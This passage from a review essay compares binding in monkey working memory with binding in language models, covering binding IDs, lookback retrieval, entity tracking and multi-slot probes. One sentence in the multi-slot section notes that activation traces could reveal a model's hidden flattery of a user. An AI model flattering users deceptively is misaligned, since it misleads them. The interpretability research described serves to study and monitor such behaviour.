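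The version with the cue first gave a similar result. During the first delay, a decoder could read the cue about as well on swap trials as on correct ones in the first monkey, and slightly less well in the second. After the colours appeared, its accuracy on swap trials was 20–38 percentage points lower than on correct trials in the first monkey and 23–35 points lower in the second. On swap trials, the monkeys seem to have remembered the cue until they had to use it.

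These results complicate the use of swaps as a measure of binding. In both the palimpsest model and the misbinding formula of Johnston and colleagues, swaps arise from the stored pattern, but a brain can also swap items by reading from the wrong subspace. Artificial networks trained on similar tasks swap much less often than monkeys or people. Alleman and colleagues suggest that such networks can specialise in a single task, while a brain has to stay flexible.

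### Matching objects across two systems

So far, each item has had all its relevant features in one place. But the brain often has to combine two incomplete records, as when a pedestrian hears two horns, sees two cars, and must work out which car made which sound. Johnston and Freedman call this the *assignment problem* in *Redundant representations are required to disambiguate simultaneously presented complex stimuli*.

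If hearing recorded only the sound of each horn and vision only the appearance of each car, the pedestrian would have to guess which horn belonged to which car. There are N! ways to match N sounds with N cars, so the chance of an error is 1 − 1/N!, which is 50% for two cars and 83% for three. Unless the pedestrian can match them from previous knowledge, hearing and vision need to share a feature, such as direction.

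The best strategy is to choose the match that makes the squared differences in the shared feature as small as possible. Suppose the cars appear at −5° and 5°, and the horns seem to come from −3° and 8°. The correct match gives 2² + 3² = 13, and the swapped match gives 13² + 8² = 233. An error occurs when noise reverses the order of the objects in one system but not in the other. For two objects a distance δ apart, the probability is approximately

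> P(error) ≈ Q(−δ / √(2D_X)) + Q(−δ / √(2D_Y))

D_X and D_Y are the variances of the two systems' estimates, and Q is the same function as in the misbinding formula. If vision has a standard deviation of 2° and hearing one of 5°, the error rate is about 0.2% for cars 20° apart, 8% at 10° and 28% at 5°. At 10°, nearly all the errors come from hearing, so better eyesight would barely reduce the error rate.

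Both systems must use neurons and spikes to represent the shared feature, which leaves fewer for everything else. Sharing more features makes wrong matches rarer but each system's estimates less precise. Johnston and Freedman found that when neurons and spikes are plentiful, splitting the features of a visual scene between regions can still give a lower total error than keeping them together.

The same problem arises between two subspaces of a single population. If one subspace holds colours and another holds shapes, making them orthogonal prevents colours from interfering with shapes but does not record which colour goes with which shape. Pairing them requires something the two subspaces share, such as a location attached to each colour and each shape. Errors in that location would produce illusory conjunctions, as Ashby and colleagues proposed for people. Johnston and Freedman also trained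 a feedforward network to do this matching, and it learned to do it about as reliably as their theory allows.

### Orthogonal codes for tasks and actions

Many reports of orthogonal subspaces concern tasks rather than objects. Suppose a person must sort pictures by colour in one context and by shape in another. A network can learn this by projecting its inputs randomly into many dimensions, which is quick but not very robust. Or it can learn a more structured code that emphasises the relevant feature in each context and puts the two tasks in orthogonal subspaces. Brain imaging in people and recordings from macaque prefrontal cortex fit the structured solution. Such a code stops the rule for one task from interfering with the other. It could do this even if the person saw only one picture at a time and had no second object to confuse with the first.

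Two subspaces can hold the same item. *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation* describes two subspaces in the lateral prefrontal cortex that both carried the location of a single target. One held it throughout the trial, and the other held it only after a distractor had disappeared, when the animal could presumably start preparing its eye movement. The separation would let the animal remember a place without moving its eyes towards it.

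Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025, *Nature*), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, studied the opposite arrangement, in which different tasks use the same subspaces. Monkeys switched between three tasks that shared some sensory subspaces, which represented stimulus features, and some motor subspaces, which represented actions. During each task, the brain transformed activity in the relevant sensory subspace into activity in the relevant motor subspace. As the monkeys worked out which task they were doing, the brain gradually changed which subspaces it engaged. This flexible routing links a feature to a response, but it does not explain how the same neurons would keep the features of two objects apart.

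## How language models label which attribute goes with which entity

In the monkey experiments, one population of neurons had to hold several items at once. A language model instead keeps a separate vector for every word it reads. If it reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, it represents the two people and the two countries in four different vectors, so their patterns don't merge. But it still needs some way to connect Thailand with Bob.

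### One vector per token

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token, called its *residual stream*. The model is a stack of layers, each of which reads the vectors and adds to them. The vector for "France" at first represents only the word, and later layers add information about its context.

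Tokens receive information from each other through *attention*. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector. To update a token, the head takes the inner product of that token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens. As in Slot Attention, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head uses them to average the values:

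> added vector = w₁ · value₁ + w₂ · value₂ + …

If one attention score is much higher than the rest, the head more or less copies the corresponding value. A token can't receive information from later tokens.

A transformer represents Bob at one token and his country, Thailand, at another. The separate vectors at these tokens work like the slots described earlier, except that each of those slots held a whole object. To link Bob to Thailand, the model therefore needs a feature that the two tokens share.

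### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that a language model links an entity to its attribute by giving both the same abstract label, which they called a *binding ID*. If a passage says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, the model would give Alice and France one label and Bob and Thailand another. When asked which city Bob lives in, it would find the country with Bob's label and name its capital. They tested the idea mainly on Meta's LLaMA-30b.

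If the idea is right, the vectors at the token "France" should contain the country and its label, but nothing about Alice in particular. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorisability. They tested it by running the model on a second text about other people and countries, then replacing the vectors for "France" with those for the second text's first country. The model now gave the new country's capital for Alice, and its answer for Bob didn't change. The second text never mentioned Alice, so the copied vectors can't have contained her name.

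Perhaps the model simply connects each person with the nearest country. LLaMA encodes positions in a way that lets researchers make a vector appear to be somewhere else in the text, so Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the two countries past each other. Even when the countries had fully exchanged positions, the answers hardly changed. The same was true when they exchanged the two people. (The model did slightly favour whichever country seemed to come later, and the accuracies below correct for this bias.)

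Feng and Steinhardt then proposed that the model attaches a label by simple addition:

> Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

Here Γ(a, k) is the vector at the token for attribute a in pair k, f(a) represents the attribute, and b(k) is the label. Entities follow the same formula with their own f and b. Nobody can observe b(k) directly, but the difference between two labels is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt sampled 500 texts and subtracted the average vector for the first country from the average vector for the second. The countries vary at random, so f(a) cancels out and b(1) − b(0) remains. Adding this difference to France and subtracting it from Thailand should swap their labels.

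| Labels exchanged | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| people only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Accuracy here means agreement with the original text. Swapping the labels on one side made the model give nearly everyone the other person's city, and swapping them on both sides restored the right answers. The answer therefore depends on whether the labels match, not on which label a person has. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) studies how such labels arise during training and applies a similar test, using names held out from the estimates.

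Exchanging the labels also affects further reasoning. In a harder version of the task, the model was told that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France and that "the person living in Paris likes tan", and had to infer that Elizabeth likes tan. The larger LLaMA-65b answered 73–79% of these questions correctly. Exchanging labels on one side lowered this to 24–28%, and exchanging them on both sides brought it back to 71–77%.

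Labels (binding IDs) from one kind of text often work in another. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%). Replacement labels estimated from other texts about capitals raised accuracy to 88%, and labels from texts about coloured shapes raised it to 71%. But models don't always use binding IDs. In a multiple-choice task, a different model seemed to store each option and its letter together in the vectors at the end of the option, without an abstract label to link them.

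### Why adding a label is enough

The formula for binding IDs has no conjunctive term. It has the same form as the additive code for position and value, which could not distinguish the two scenes with juice offers. Suppose a model added up the labelled vectors for the whole text, with b for people's labels and b′ for countries':

> true pairs: f(Alice) + b(0) + f(France) + b′(0) + f(Bob) + b(1) + f(Thailand) + b′(1)
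>
> swapped pairs: f(Alice) + b(0) + f(Thailand) + b′(0) + f(Bob) + b(1) + f(France) + b′(1)

The two totals are equal, so the labels would not show which attribute goes with which country. They work in a transformer only because each label is stored at the same token as its country, and each country has its own token. A model that had to represent several entities at one token would need another way to match them with their attributes.

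Attention supplies the multiplication that the labels lack. Each country's weight depends on its label, and the head multiplies this weight by a value that depends on the country. Without softmax, the head would compute

> (query · label₁) · value₁ + (query · label₂) · value₂

which is Smolensky's formula for unbinding a tensor product, with labels as roles and countries as fillers. The difference is that a tensor product adds all its pairs into one grid, while a transformer keeps them in a list and goes through the list each time it needs an answer.

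Softmax also makes the angle between labels less important, because its weights depend only on the differences between scores. If two labels of equal length have a cosine of 0.9, a query that matches one of them might give scores of 4 and 3.6, and the head would split its attention 60 to 40. If the query and keys are large enough to give scores of 40 and 36, the split is 98 to 2, even though the cosine is still 0.9. As in the theory of Johnston and colleagues, telling two patterns apart depends on the distance between them relative to the noise, which the angle alone doesn't determine.

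Alice's country and Bob's country are represented in the same subspace, not in orthogonal ones. Replacing France with Thailand moves the vector by f(Thailand) − f(France) whatever the label is, so the subspace correlation is 1. A decoder that learned to read Alice's country would read Bob's equally well. Binding IDs avoid the trade-off between misbinding and generalisation, but they require a vector for every token and a search through those vectors.

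Two labels can still be too similar for the model to distinguish reliably. Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels in a smaller LLaMA model and replaced them with mixtures of two label differences. Most mixtures worked, including some with negative weights, so the labels seem to come from a continuous subspace rather than a fixed list. When the two new labels were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%. If binding works this way, the model should make misbinding errors, in which it names another entity's attribute from the text, usually that of the entity with the most similar label.

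### Labels that count

Which entities have similar labels depends on what the labels encode. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that labels mostly encode the order in which a text introduces the entities. They gave Llama2-7B texts that listed the contents of seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and ended with "Box Z contains the". In the middle layers, the vectors for the box named in that last phrase lay along one main direction, arranged by the box's place in that order.

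They then moved the vector for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. The boxes contained, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. After steps one to six, the model answered stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, respectively. It repeated the map and skipped the coat because each item corresponds to a range along the direction, and a step can stay within one range or jump over the next.

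The direction measures the order of the boxes, not distance in the text. Putting filler words before the list changed every token's position but not the order of the boxes, and the vectors followed the order. This explains how order can matter when Feng and Steinhardt found that position hardly does. They moved vectors that already had their labels, whereas order determines which label the model adds. The direction was still present when the text only listed objects and boxes without putting anything inside them, so it is a count that the model uses for binding and does not itself record that two things are bound.

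Many texts state several facts about each person, so a single count isn't enough. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts like "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", followed by a similar sentence about Jose. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the vectors for the cities formed a grid, with one direction for the order of the people and another for the order of the relations ("hails from", "resides in"). As the researchers moved a city's vector around the grid, the model favoured that city most when the vector was in the cell that matched the question. Disturbing the vectors along the grid lowered accuracy considerably, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect. The grid is again additive, and it again works because each city has its own token.

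### Looking back twice

When a question mentions Bob, the new "Bob" token has no label yet, so the model has to get the label from Bob's earlier mention before it can find the matching attribute. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

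Between about layers 20 and 34, the tokens for the characters and objects carry labels for their order. By layers 33–38, the model has copied the labels for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", which also has its own order label as the second drink. At the end of the question, the model uses copies of Carla's and the cup's labels to find "coffee". It first retrieves only the order label for "coffee", then uses that label to retrieve the word itself between layers 52 and 56.

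Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a *lookback*. The model puts one copy of a label, the *address*, next to information it may use later, and another copy, the *pointer*, at the token where the information will be used. Attention matches the pointer with the address and copies the information, called the *payload*, to that token. This arrangement is useful when the model reads a story before the question about it.

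To test this account, they wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the same place in the original prompt. Copying it after layer 56 produced the answer "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so the copied vector must have encoded "first drink" rather than the answer itself.

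If either lookback fails, the model should name the wrong drink from the story, even if every label is in the right place. The monkeys in the colour task made similar errors when they selected the wrong item from a largely correct memory.

### Position, name and answer

Most of this evidence comes from short lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that *positional* retrieval, in which the model looks up an item by its order ("the second clause"), becomes unreliable in long lists. Models supplement it with *lexical* retrieval, which looks up "the clause about Ann", and *reflexive* retrieval, which uses a direct pointer to the answer's own token.

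Reflexive retrieval is useful when the answer comes before the word the question mentions. For example, if the text says "Tim loves tea", the answer to "Who loves tea?" is "Tim". The token "Tim" comes before "tea", so it can't contain anything about tea, and a search for "the name that goes with tea" would not find it. The model can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at the later token, "tea".

Normally all three routes lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on two texts and copied the vector at the last token of the second text into the first:

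| Clause | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The question in the second text is about clause 2, which pairs Ann with pie. If the copied vector contains a position, the model should answer "jam", which is in clause 2 of the original text. If it contains the name Ann, the model should answer "ale", and if it points to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie".

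"Pie" is also the correct answer to the second text, so the vector might have contained the answer instead of a pointer. To check, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", which doesn't appear in the original. Copying the vector just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer did not make it output "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The earlier vector must have held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original text.

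In lists of 20 clauses, position almost always determined the answer at the beginning and end, but only about 20% of the time in the middle. Many of the other answers in the middle came from clauses near the one position indicated. The lexical route mostly made up for the weak positional signal when the answer was the last item in its clause, and the reflexive route did when it was the first. The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the researchers tested two of these on all ten tasks. The 20% does not measure accuracy, because in ordinary text the other two routes also point to the right clause.

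Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three routes into one formula, which gives clause i the score

> score(i) = w_P · (bell curve centred on clause i_P) + w_L · [1 if i = i_L] + w_R · [1 if i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses that position, name and pointer indicate. The bell curve is wider in the middle of the list, and w_L and w_R also vary with the clause. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a small Gemma model, these had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own probabilities, where 1 means identical. A formula with only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than giving every clause the same probability (0.50). The researchers fitted the formula to averages over many texts, so 0.95 doesn't mean the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

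The three routes should fail in different ways. Positional retrieval should confuse neighbouring clauses, mainly in the middle of a list. Lexical retrieval should confuse clauses that contain the same or similar names, wherever they are. A reflexive pointer should rarely lead to the wrong target, but if the model chose the wrong pointer, the retrieval will be wrong too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put up to 500 tokens of filler between clauses. Lexical retrieval weakened, and the positional signal for the first half of the list almost disappeared except at the first clause. They suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

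### Crowded addresses

Labels in the middle of a list may be unreliable because they are too close together. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) compared the vector at the end of a question about the first fact in a list with the vector at the end of a question about the second. The difference was nearly the same for lists with different names. Zhou averaged this difference over several four-fact lists and added it to the vector for questions about new lists. Qwen2.5-7B then answered with the intended fact from the new list 84% of the time, compared with 54% for a Gemma model and 36% for a Llama model.

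The model tracks the order of facts rather than the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In 96–99% of cases, questions about people like Carol produced vectors closer to the typical vector for the second fact than to the typical vector for the third.

In lists of up to eight facts, the later ones had addresses that were closer together. Zhou assumes that noise shifts the question's vector and that the model reads the fact with the nearest address. If the nearest other address is a distance d away and the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the chance of reading the wrong fact is at least

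> Q(−d / 2σ)

with the same Q as in the misbinding formula. The spacing of the addresses explained 82% of the variation in how well the added vectors worked within each model. In most lists, they worked best for the first fact, worse in the middle and slightly better again for the last. This fits the errors that positional retrieval predicts, and it resembles the monkeys' tendency to recall a place at a neighbouring rank.

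Crowding should also limit how many pairs a model can remember. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how recall in small open models falls as a list gets longer. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, the number of pairs at which recall fell halfway to chance grew by roughly three quarters each time model size doubled. The scores don't distinguish misbinding from forgetting, so they can't confirm that crowding is the cause.

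### When the facts change

Labels fixed by order of mention could become a problem if the facts change later in the text. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave models texts such as "Box R contains the rabbit. Box S contains the sock", then told them to swap the contents of the two boxes and asked what Box R contained. A model could update its record when it read about the swap, or it could leave the record alone and look up Box S's label instead of Box R's when asked.

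Their experiments with Gemma and Llama models support the second account. Information about the sock went straight from its original token to the answer, without passing through an updated record of Box R. Information about the boxes went through the sentence about the swap. By contrast, when the monkeys reordered a sequence, the items moved between subspaces. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions, compared with 34% for 38 randomly chosen heads. If a model fails to apply the swap, it should give the old answer, "rabbit".

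Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found no running record of the boxes either. Their texts described objects being added to, removed from or moved between seven boxes. At the end of a question about one box, probes of CodeLlama-13B predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object mentioned in the text was in that box. Probes for each object's box stayed below 30% accuracy. The model seems to gather the information about a box only when the question is about that box.

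To add an object to a box, the model uses much the same labels as for the original contents. To remove one, it marks the object as removed at the object's token, which makes it less likely to name that object later. Erasing this mark made the model name the object again. Probes also found a record of the removal at the box's token, but erasing that record did not have this effect, so the model doesn't seem to use the information it holds there about which box the object left.

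A mark that records only "hat" and "removed" is feature information without binding information. It gives the right answer as long as there is only one hat and it never returns. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it would fail, and measured how often the model wrongly left out the object:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
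| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark corrected 59–74% of the failures in the first two situations. It corrected only 24% of CodeLlama's failures with the peach, probably because the model also has to work out that the peach went into Box 0 after it left Box 1.

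## Two entities in one vector

Additive labels work only when each entity and each attribute has its own token. Orthogonal subspaces could let a single token's vector describe two entities by giving each entity its own set of directions. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested whether language models store two entities this way and whether they use the stored information.

### Reading two characters from one full stop

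Most of the experiments used Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers. Bogdan and Lindsey prepared 10,000 texts, each introducing eight fictional characters. Every character had one of 15 traits, such as brave, patient or organised, and four sentences of description implied which one. The researchers recorded the model's layer 45 vector at the full stop of each sentence. They then trained a probe to predict the traits of the current character and all the earlier ones from that one vector.

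An ordinary linear probe has a single set of weights for each trait, but "brave" may have one direction when the brave character is the current one and another direction when the text has moved on. The *multi-slot probe* therefore contains several *slot classifiers*, each of which scores all 15 traits with its own weights. It also has a *router* for each character, which sets how much each classifier counts for that character. With four classifiers, the prediction for one character is

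> probabilities = softmax(α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + α₃z₃ + α₄z₄)

Here z₁ contains the first classifier's 15 scores, z₂ the second's, and so on. The character's router calculates the weights α₁ to α₄, which add up to 1, from the same vector. The classifiers had no assigned roles. The routers and classifiers were trained together on 80% of the texts and tested on the remaining 20%.

After training, one classifier specialised in the character the text was currently describing, and another in the character described just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the *current-entity slot* and the *prior-entity slot*. The probe predicted the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's with high accuracy. Earlier characters' traits were harder to read, except for the first character's, which remained readable far into the text.

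The probe's overall accuracy depends on how many slots it has:

| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |

Each text requires 144 predictions, of which 32 concern the current character and 28 the previous one. A probe that always got the current character right and guessed the rest at random would score about 27%, and one that also always got the previous character right would score about 46%. The scores in the first two columns are close to these figures. A probe with one slot has to give every character the same prediction at a given full stop, so the higher score in the second column means the same vector contains a second trait that a linear classifier can read.

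The same two slots appeared in conversations where a user and an AI assistant took turns describing characters. Another slot held characters the current speaker had described earlier, whether that speaker was the user or the assistant. The slots therefore work as relative roles, such as "previous" or "same speaker", and the researchers found no slot reserved for the user or the assistant.

### How perpendicular are the slots?

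The weights of the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.11, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 84°. Bogdan and Lindsey also compared how the traits are arranged within each slot. For each of the 105 possible pairs of the 15 traits, they measured how similar the two traits' weights were in the current-entity slot and in the prior-entity slot. The correlation between these two sets of similarities was 0.34.

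Under a pure tensor product, the second number would be much higher, because each role has an undistorted copy of the same filler space. If "brave" is twice as similar to "ambitious" as to "calm" in one slot, the same must be true in the other. Without noise, the correlation between the two lists would be 1. It would also be 1 if one slot were a rotated copy of the other, because rotation doesn't change the angles between vectors. The prior-entity slot therefore does not look like a simple rotated copy of the current-entity slot.

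Both numbers describe classifier weights, but orthogonality concerns how the activity itself moves when a trait changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the direction of this movement a *pattern* and the direction from which a classifier reads the trait most easily a *filter*. The two can point in very different directions. In the earlier tensor-product example, the role vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) were 53° apart, with a cosine of 0.6. The filters that read them without crosstalk are their dual vectors, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), which are 127° apart, with a cosine of −0.6.

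The best filters depend on the noise. When it is very strong, picking up signal matters more than cancelling crosstalk, so the filters turn towards the patterns and the cosine between the filters approaches 0.6. At an intermediate noise level, the filters are perpendicular. If each stored value has a variance of 1, this happens to the filters that minimise the squared error when the noise variance is 0.8 in every direction. Perpendicular filters therefore do not imply that the patterns are perpendicular.

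*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) explains that when a linear model's input contains both a signal and a distractor, the distractor largely determines the direction of the model's weights. For the classifier that reads the current character's trait, the previous character's trait is a distractor, so training turns the weights away from it.

A probe's filter and pattern can differ greatly in real models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained 150 probes to predict whether a vector from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into a prompt without reasoning. The median cosine between a probe's filter and its pattern was 0.30 for a Llama model and 0.23 for a Qwen model. The filters also depended more on the training questions than the patterns did. When they trained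 each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions, the two least similar filters typically had a cosine of 0.82–0.84, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

The correlation of 0.11 is therefore weak evidence for orthogonal subspaces. The accuracy of the two classifiers supports the weaker claim that the patterns for current and previous traits are not parallel. If they were parallel, no linear classifier could decode the previous trait separately from the current one.

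The correlation of 0.34 is also hard to interpret. Unstable filters would lower it. The researchers had also deliberately chosen traits with distinct meanings, and if all the pairs of traits are about equally dissimilar, even a little noise can hide a shared arrangement.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the matching geometry that a tensor product predicts. The study used dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently. For 171 emotions, it compared the direction for the present speaker's emotion with the direction for the other speaker's. The two sets of directions were nearly orthogonal, but the similarities among the emotions were highly consistent from one set to the other. These directions came from average activity, so they are patterns rather than filters. That difference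 in method could explain the disagreement with the 0.34, and so could the larger and more varied set of concepts. The directions for the other speaker's emotion also seem to include how the present speaker might react to it, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.

The full-stop vectors that Zhang and McCoy studied also encode two entities, a subject and an object. Probes built from one shared set of word vectors could decode both, so Zhang and McCoy suggest that the model may represent a word similarly in both roles. But the matrix W in their formula can distort each role's copy of the word vectors differently, so a good fit cannot establish that the two copies have the same geometry.

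### When the model uses the previous character

A probe can read information that the model itself ignores. To find out what Qwen3-32B does with the prior-entity slot, Bogdan and Lindsey changed its internal activity while it answered four kinds of question, with 200 trials for each. The texts were now lists of six characters, each described in one short sentence such as "Alice is tall".

The first question was who came after Alice. The researchers ran the model on two lists:

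| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | Zed | Alice | Bob | Carol | David | Elaine |
| Second list | Zed | Carol | Bob | Alice | David | Elaine |

Bob's and David's sentences are identical in both lists, but different characters come before them. Copying the activity at these two sentences from the second list into the original shifted the model's answer from Bob towards David. Copying only the attention keys had a larger effect than copying only the values. This suggests that the model answers by searching for the token that marks Alice as the previous character.

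The second question was whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. Using 1,000 other lists, the researchers averaged the activity at a character's trait for each trait the previous character could have. They used averages because activity copied from a list with a conflict might already contain the conclusion that there was one. If Alice was tall and Bob was cool, they subtracted the direction for "the previous character is tall" from the activity at "cool" and added the one for "the previous character is uncool". This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and the reverse change made it less likely.

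This worked when applied to the input of the layer's *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately, but not when applied to the keys and values. The MLP therefore seems to compare the two characters within a single vector. The comparison does not require information about which character has which trait, since cool and uncool conflict either way.

The other two questions concerned individual characters. In one, the model had to say whether anyone in the list was tall. Copying activity from Alice's sentence in a list where she was tall made the model more likely to say yes, but copying activity from Bob's sentence, where the prior-entity slot contained "tall", had almost no effect. In the other, the model had to name the tall character. Exchanging the information at Alice's and Carol's own sentences changed the answer, but exchanging the information about them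 at the next characters' sentences did not.

The result for "is anyone tall?" is the more informative of the two because every character's own sentence pointed to "no", so even a weak search of the prior-entity slots could have raised the probability of "yes". When the model had to name the tall character, Alice's sentence still contained the complete answer, so a backup route could have gone undetected.

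A later layer can use a trait only if it has learned to read the directions that encode it, so the same information can be available for one computation and not for another. The heads that look up facts apparently read the current-entity directions, so they can hardly use a trait in the prior-entity directions. This may also explain why Feng and Steinhardt could copy "France" between texts without disturbing the answer about Bob. The copied activity would have included any trace of a previous person, but the model would not have used that trace to look up a country.

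Other studies have found similar gaps between what a model encodes and what it uses. Tang and colleagues found that the boxes' tokens kept a record of removed objects that the model did not use. In Zhang and McCoy's experiments, OLMo-2-13B read a sentence and then had to complete its passive version. Copying activity changed the answer mainly at the subject's own token in early layers and at the last token in later layers. The full stop also encoded the subject, but it does not seem to have been the main source of the answer.

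This distinction matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its vectors. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that traces of a user's opinion in the vectors at the assistant's tokens could reveal hidden flattery, but only if those traces affect the reply. They also warn that researchers who name a feature by looking at the text where it is most active, a common method, could mistake a fact about the previous entity for one about the current entity.

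### Two bindings on one word

In ordinary text, the limits of the prior-entity slot rarely matter, because each character has tokens of their own. To take this help away, Bogdan and Lindsey wrote sentences in which two people share an object:

> Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.

The model then had to complete a sentence such as "Bob is the one who prepares", where the answer is "drinks". This poses the same problem as the swapped scene in the four-unit code. If each object's token just added up the names and verbs in its sentence, "food" and "drinks" would have the same total.

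The researchers made 100 versions of the text with four questions each. Random guessing would score 50%, and a model that bound one of the two people to each object and guessed about the other would score 75%. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made frequent mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently.

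Most models were nearly perfect in a control condition where every fact had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."). They also did much better in a second control, where the people came after the object, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". In that order, the model can store "food, prepared" at Alice's token and "food, consumed" at Bob's. The grammar is no simpler, so the difficulty seems to come from having to attach two facts to one token.

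It is not known how the two successful models do this. Bogdan and Lindsey propose three possibilities. A model could add together a conjunctive pattern for each pair, such as Alice-prepares. It could put Alice and "prepares" in one slot of the vector and Bob and "consumes" in another, as binding by subspace would. Or it could avoid the problem by storing one pair in the vector at "food" and the other in the vector at the full stop. A fourth possibility is that the model finds the "prepares" whose subject is Bob, identifies its sentence as the second, and looks up that sentence's object. Only the first two possibilities would put two bindings in one vector, so a correct answer is not evidence of orthogonal slots.

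The test also required an immediate answer. A model that can write out its reasoning first will often split the sentence into separate statements, which gives each binding its own tokens again.

### Rotating the right word into place

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Melody Li and Taylor Webb trained small networks on a task that also requires two items at once. Each problem gives one example of a rule and then two new words. For example, "cat dog dog, sun hat" continues with "hat" under the ABB rule, and "cat dog cat, sun hat" continues with "sun" under the ABA rule. The actual problems used arbitrary tokens instead of words. Their main network was a 12-layer transformer the size of GPT-2 Small.

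To identify the rule, three attention heads in an early layer compare the third word with the two before it and produce a signal for ABA or ABB that hardly depends on the words themselves. The network then has to apply the rule at the last word, "hat", where it needs information about both "sun" and "hat" to choose between them.

According to Li and Webb, the network puts the two new words in separate subspaces of this last vector, one for role A and one for role B. It then rotates the subspaces if the rule is ABA and does not rotate them if it is ABB. In a two-dimensional example, the horizontal axis encodes the first word, the vertical axis encodes the second, and the final layers read only the vertical axis. With ABB, they read the second word from the point (x, y). With ABA, a quarter turn moves the point to (−y, x), and the same layers read the first word. In Panichello and Buschman's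 monkeys, the neural representations of the colours changed in a similar way, from separate subspaces to a common format for output.

To test this account, Li and Webb trained decoders on problems with one rule and tested them on the other. The two new words were always the same pair, in either order. A decoder trained on ABA learns to tell whether "sun" is the answer, which under that rule means that "sun" came first. Under ABB, a word that comes first is the wrong answer. The test therefore shows whether the decoder has been reading the word's role or the answer:

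| Layer | Agreement with the word's role | Agreement with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 71% | 29% |
| 6 | 27% | 73% |
| 7–11 | 0% | 100% |

The vector clearly changes from representing roles to representing the answer, but the evidence for separate subspaces is weaker. Because there were only two possible words, the identity of the last word determined both roles, and that word's vector contains its identity from the start. The scores in the early layers would therefore be perfect even if the vector did not yet contain "sun". A plot of the activity across layers shows an arc, as a rotation would, but the network might also produce one by copying in the right word and suppressing the other. Li and Webb found that their networks differ from large pretrained models in this step. Earlier work had found that those models apply such rules with two further types of attention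 head instead of a rotation.

### What the training data changes

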